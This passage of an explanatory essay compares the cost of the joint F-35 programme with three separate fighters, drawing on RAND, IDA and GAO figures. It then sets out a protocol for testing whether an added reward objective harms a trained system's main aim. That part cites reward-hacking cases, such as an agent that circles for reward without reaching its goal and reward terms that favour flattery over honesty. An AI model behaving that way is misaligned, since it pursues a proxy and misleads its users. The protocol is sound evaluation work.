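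They first calculated the most that two services could save by buying equal numbers of an identical fighter. Each service would save half the development cost. Each doubling of production typically lowers the average cost of a fighter by 13%, so each service would also save 13% on production. If development accounts for a fifth of the total cost, the saving is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 13%, or about 20%.

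They then compared four joint and four single-service aircraft programmes. After nine years, costs had risen above the original estimates by an average of 65% in the joint programmes and 24% in the single-service ones. The saving in the ideal case disappears when these averages are applied to it.

| | One joint programme | Two separate programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Planned cost of development and production | 80 | 100 |
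| Average cost growth | 65% | 24% |
| Cost after nine years | 132 | 124 |

The joint programme ends up about 6% more expensive. The difference in cost growth varied from about 30 to 44 percentage points over the years studied, so RAND treats the two totals as roughly equal. The joint programme would need to save 10.3% on operation and support to offset its extra cost growth, but RAND estimated that two services sharing everything could save only 2.9%.

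The F-35 itself had to be compared with a hypothetical alternative, three separate fighters. Their estimated cost was assumed to grow at the same rate as that of the F-22, an Air Force fighter that also had large overruns.

| Cost of the F-35 against three separate fighters | Estimate in 2001 | Estimate in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Development and production | 25% lower | 10% higher |
| Whole life, including operation and support | 16% lower | 37% to 65% higher |

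The planned savings depended on the three versions sharing parts. The goal was 80% commonality, but the versions shared less over time. Measured by airframe weight, they had about 45% to 70% in common in 2001 and 27% to 43% by 2008. These figures count parts that are similar but not identical as only 25% common. The programme office counted such parts as 82% common, which gives higher figures but a similar decline. *All For One and All for All*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the programme's head, Christopher Bogdan, later put commonality at 20% to 25% and said it was almost like having three separate production lines.

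Falling commonality is consistent with conflicting requirements having driven up costs, but doesn't prove that they did. Lorell and colleagues don't claim that sharing caused all or even most of the F-35's cost growth, and they couldn't explain why estimates for operation and support had risen so much. The gap in development and production cost was only 10%, so most of the gap in whole-life cost comes from the part they couldn't explain.

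Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-35, accused the researchers of overstating the figures by a factor of two. According to Sweetman (2014), in *No Time For Inaccuracy On JSF Costs*, the company couldn't provide a source for its numbers. A better objection was that the study relied on estimates from 2010. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Aperture* (2014) reports that the programme office had since lowered its whole-life estimate from about $1.1 trillion to $857 billion, and that Lockheed's estimate was about $782 billion. Lorell replied that the F-35 probably still wouldn't break even.

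By a rough calculation, if the programme office's 22% reduction applied to the study's totals, the F-35 would cost 7% to 29% more than three separate fighters instead of 37% to 65% more. With Lockheed's estimate, it would cost between 3% less and 17% more. Newer estimates for the three hypothetical fighters might also have been lower, which would make the F-35 look more expensive by comparison.

Horowitz (2016), in *Discussion*, a presentation for the Institute for Defense Analyses, questioned the cause. He called the RAND study creative and credible and found it consistent with the institute's own work on joint programmes. But a formula that predicts a fighter's cost from its characteristics predicted the F-35's cost well, so the aircraft wasn't unusually expensive for what it was. The institute's analysis of cost growth up to 2009 gave these causes:

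- Redesign raised the average cost per aircraft by 26%.
- Errors in the original estimate, including wrong labour rates and too low a weight, added 23%.
- Changes in the buying schedule added 5%.

Horowitz concludes that sharing a design did not cause most of the cost growth. An initial estimate that is too low also makes cost growth look worse without making the aircraft more expensive. However, his formula compares the F-35 with aircraft that have similar characteristics, so it doesn't account for the possibility that a fighter built for one service would not have needed all of them.

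More recent figures don't settle the dispute. *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), estimates that operating and supporting the American fleet until 2088 will cost $1.6 trillion. The share of time that the aircraft could perform at least one of their missions fell from 67% in 2021 to 44% in 2025. The programme office mainly blames a shortage of spare parts, slow repairs and inefficient maintenance, all of which could also affect a fighter built for one service. It lists the programme's complex international structure as a further cause, since nearly 100 rules govern how the participants share costs.

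Lorell and colleagues recommend avoiding joint fighters unless the services have identical and stable requirements. A less drastic option is to share components but not the whole aircraft. Before the F-35, the Air Force and Navy had planned separate fighters with a common engine, which would have kept some of the savings without forcing both services to use the same airframe.

### Testing an added objective

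In the simulations, researchers could change one part of the reward and watch the behaviour change. Developers of a trained system can usually do the same:

1. Record the score on each objective separately, along with at least one check of the main aim that is not part of the reward.
2. Train the system again without the added objective and change nothing else.
3. Compare the two versions on the main aim after equal effort, with the same data, computing time and amount of tuning, and repeat each run with several random seeds.
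4. Repeat the comparison with different weights on the added objective, including some above the planned one.
5. Test the additions in combination as well as one at a time.

The rewards for each objective need to be recorded separately because the total can rise while performance on the main aim falls. In the three-state loop, the circling agent earns a total of 7.01, more than the 6.76 for reaching the goal, but a separate record would show that its goal reward is 0.

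These two totals also show whether the problem is the objective or the training. If the version trained without the added objective has a worse combined score than the version trained with it, the combined objective favours the harmful behaviour, and better training won't help. If it has a better combined score, training with the added objective missed a better solution, and the developer should improve the training before concluding that the objective is at fault.

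Comparing one run with the added objective to one run without it can mislead, because scores also vary with the random seed. Suppose the main score has a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds. With five runs of each version, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a real loss of 1 point could easily go unnoticed. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 points takes 32 runs of each version. Developers who can't do that many runs should report how large a loss their test could have detected, instead of saying that they found none.

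An added objective may slow early learning without changing the final result, or speed up early learning but worsen the final result. Comparing the main score with and without the added objective at several points in training can distinguish these cases, provided both versions train until their scores level off.

The weights need testing because harm may begin suddenly, as it did with the four designs. Suppose the reward for each step closer in the loop example is w instead of 1. Going straight to the goal then earns 4.05 + 2.71w, and circling earns 7.01w. The agent goes to the goal if w is below about 0.94 and circles forever above that. Finding this threshold shows how far off the planned weight can be before the agent's behaviour changes.

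Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since ten additions can be combined in 1,024 ways. A more practical plan is to train the original system with no additions, with all of them, with each one alone, and with all but one, leaving out each in turn. For ten additions, this takes 22 versions.

Adding changes one at a time can reveal problems that removing them one at a time misses, and vice versa. In the flattery example, each change is worth 0.6 points. Either change looks safe when added alone, but removing either from the full set makes the honest answer win again. If each change were worth 1.2 points, removing one would make no difference because the other would still be enough to favour flattery, but adding them one at a time would expose both.

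Comparing four versions gives the size of such an interaction. Suppose the main score is 70 with neither change, 72 with only the first, 71 with only the second and 64 with both. If the effects simply added up, the score with both would be 73, so the interaction lowers it by 9 points. With the same standard deviation of 2 points between runs, an interaction estimated from one run of each version has a standard error of 4 points. Four runs of each version reduce it to 2 points.

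If the added objective is at fault, the developer can lower its weight, give it a potential-based form or make it conditional on success at the main task. Lowering the weight is the least reliable option, because a more capable system may find a loophole that the tested one missed. Pan and colleagues found that behaviour could change abruptly in this way when they enlarged their agents' networks, so developers should repeat the test whenever they substantially improve the system.

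Planners can't build three more fighters to measure how much sharing a design cost, so on such projects they have to compare the options before committing to one. They can prepare a separate design for each user alongside the shared one, have the same independent team estimate all of them, and update every estimate as the requirements change. They can then compare the shared design with a current alternative, rather than having to reconstruct one ten years later.
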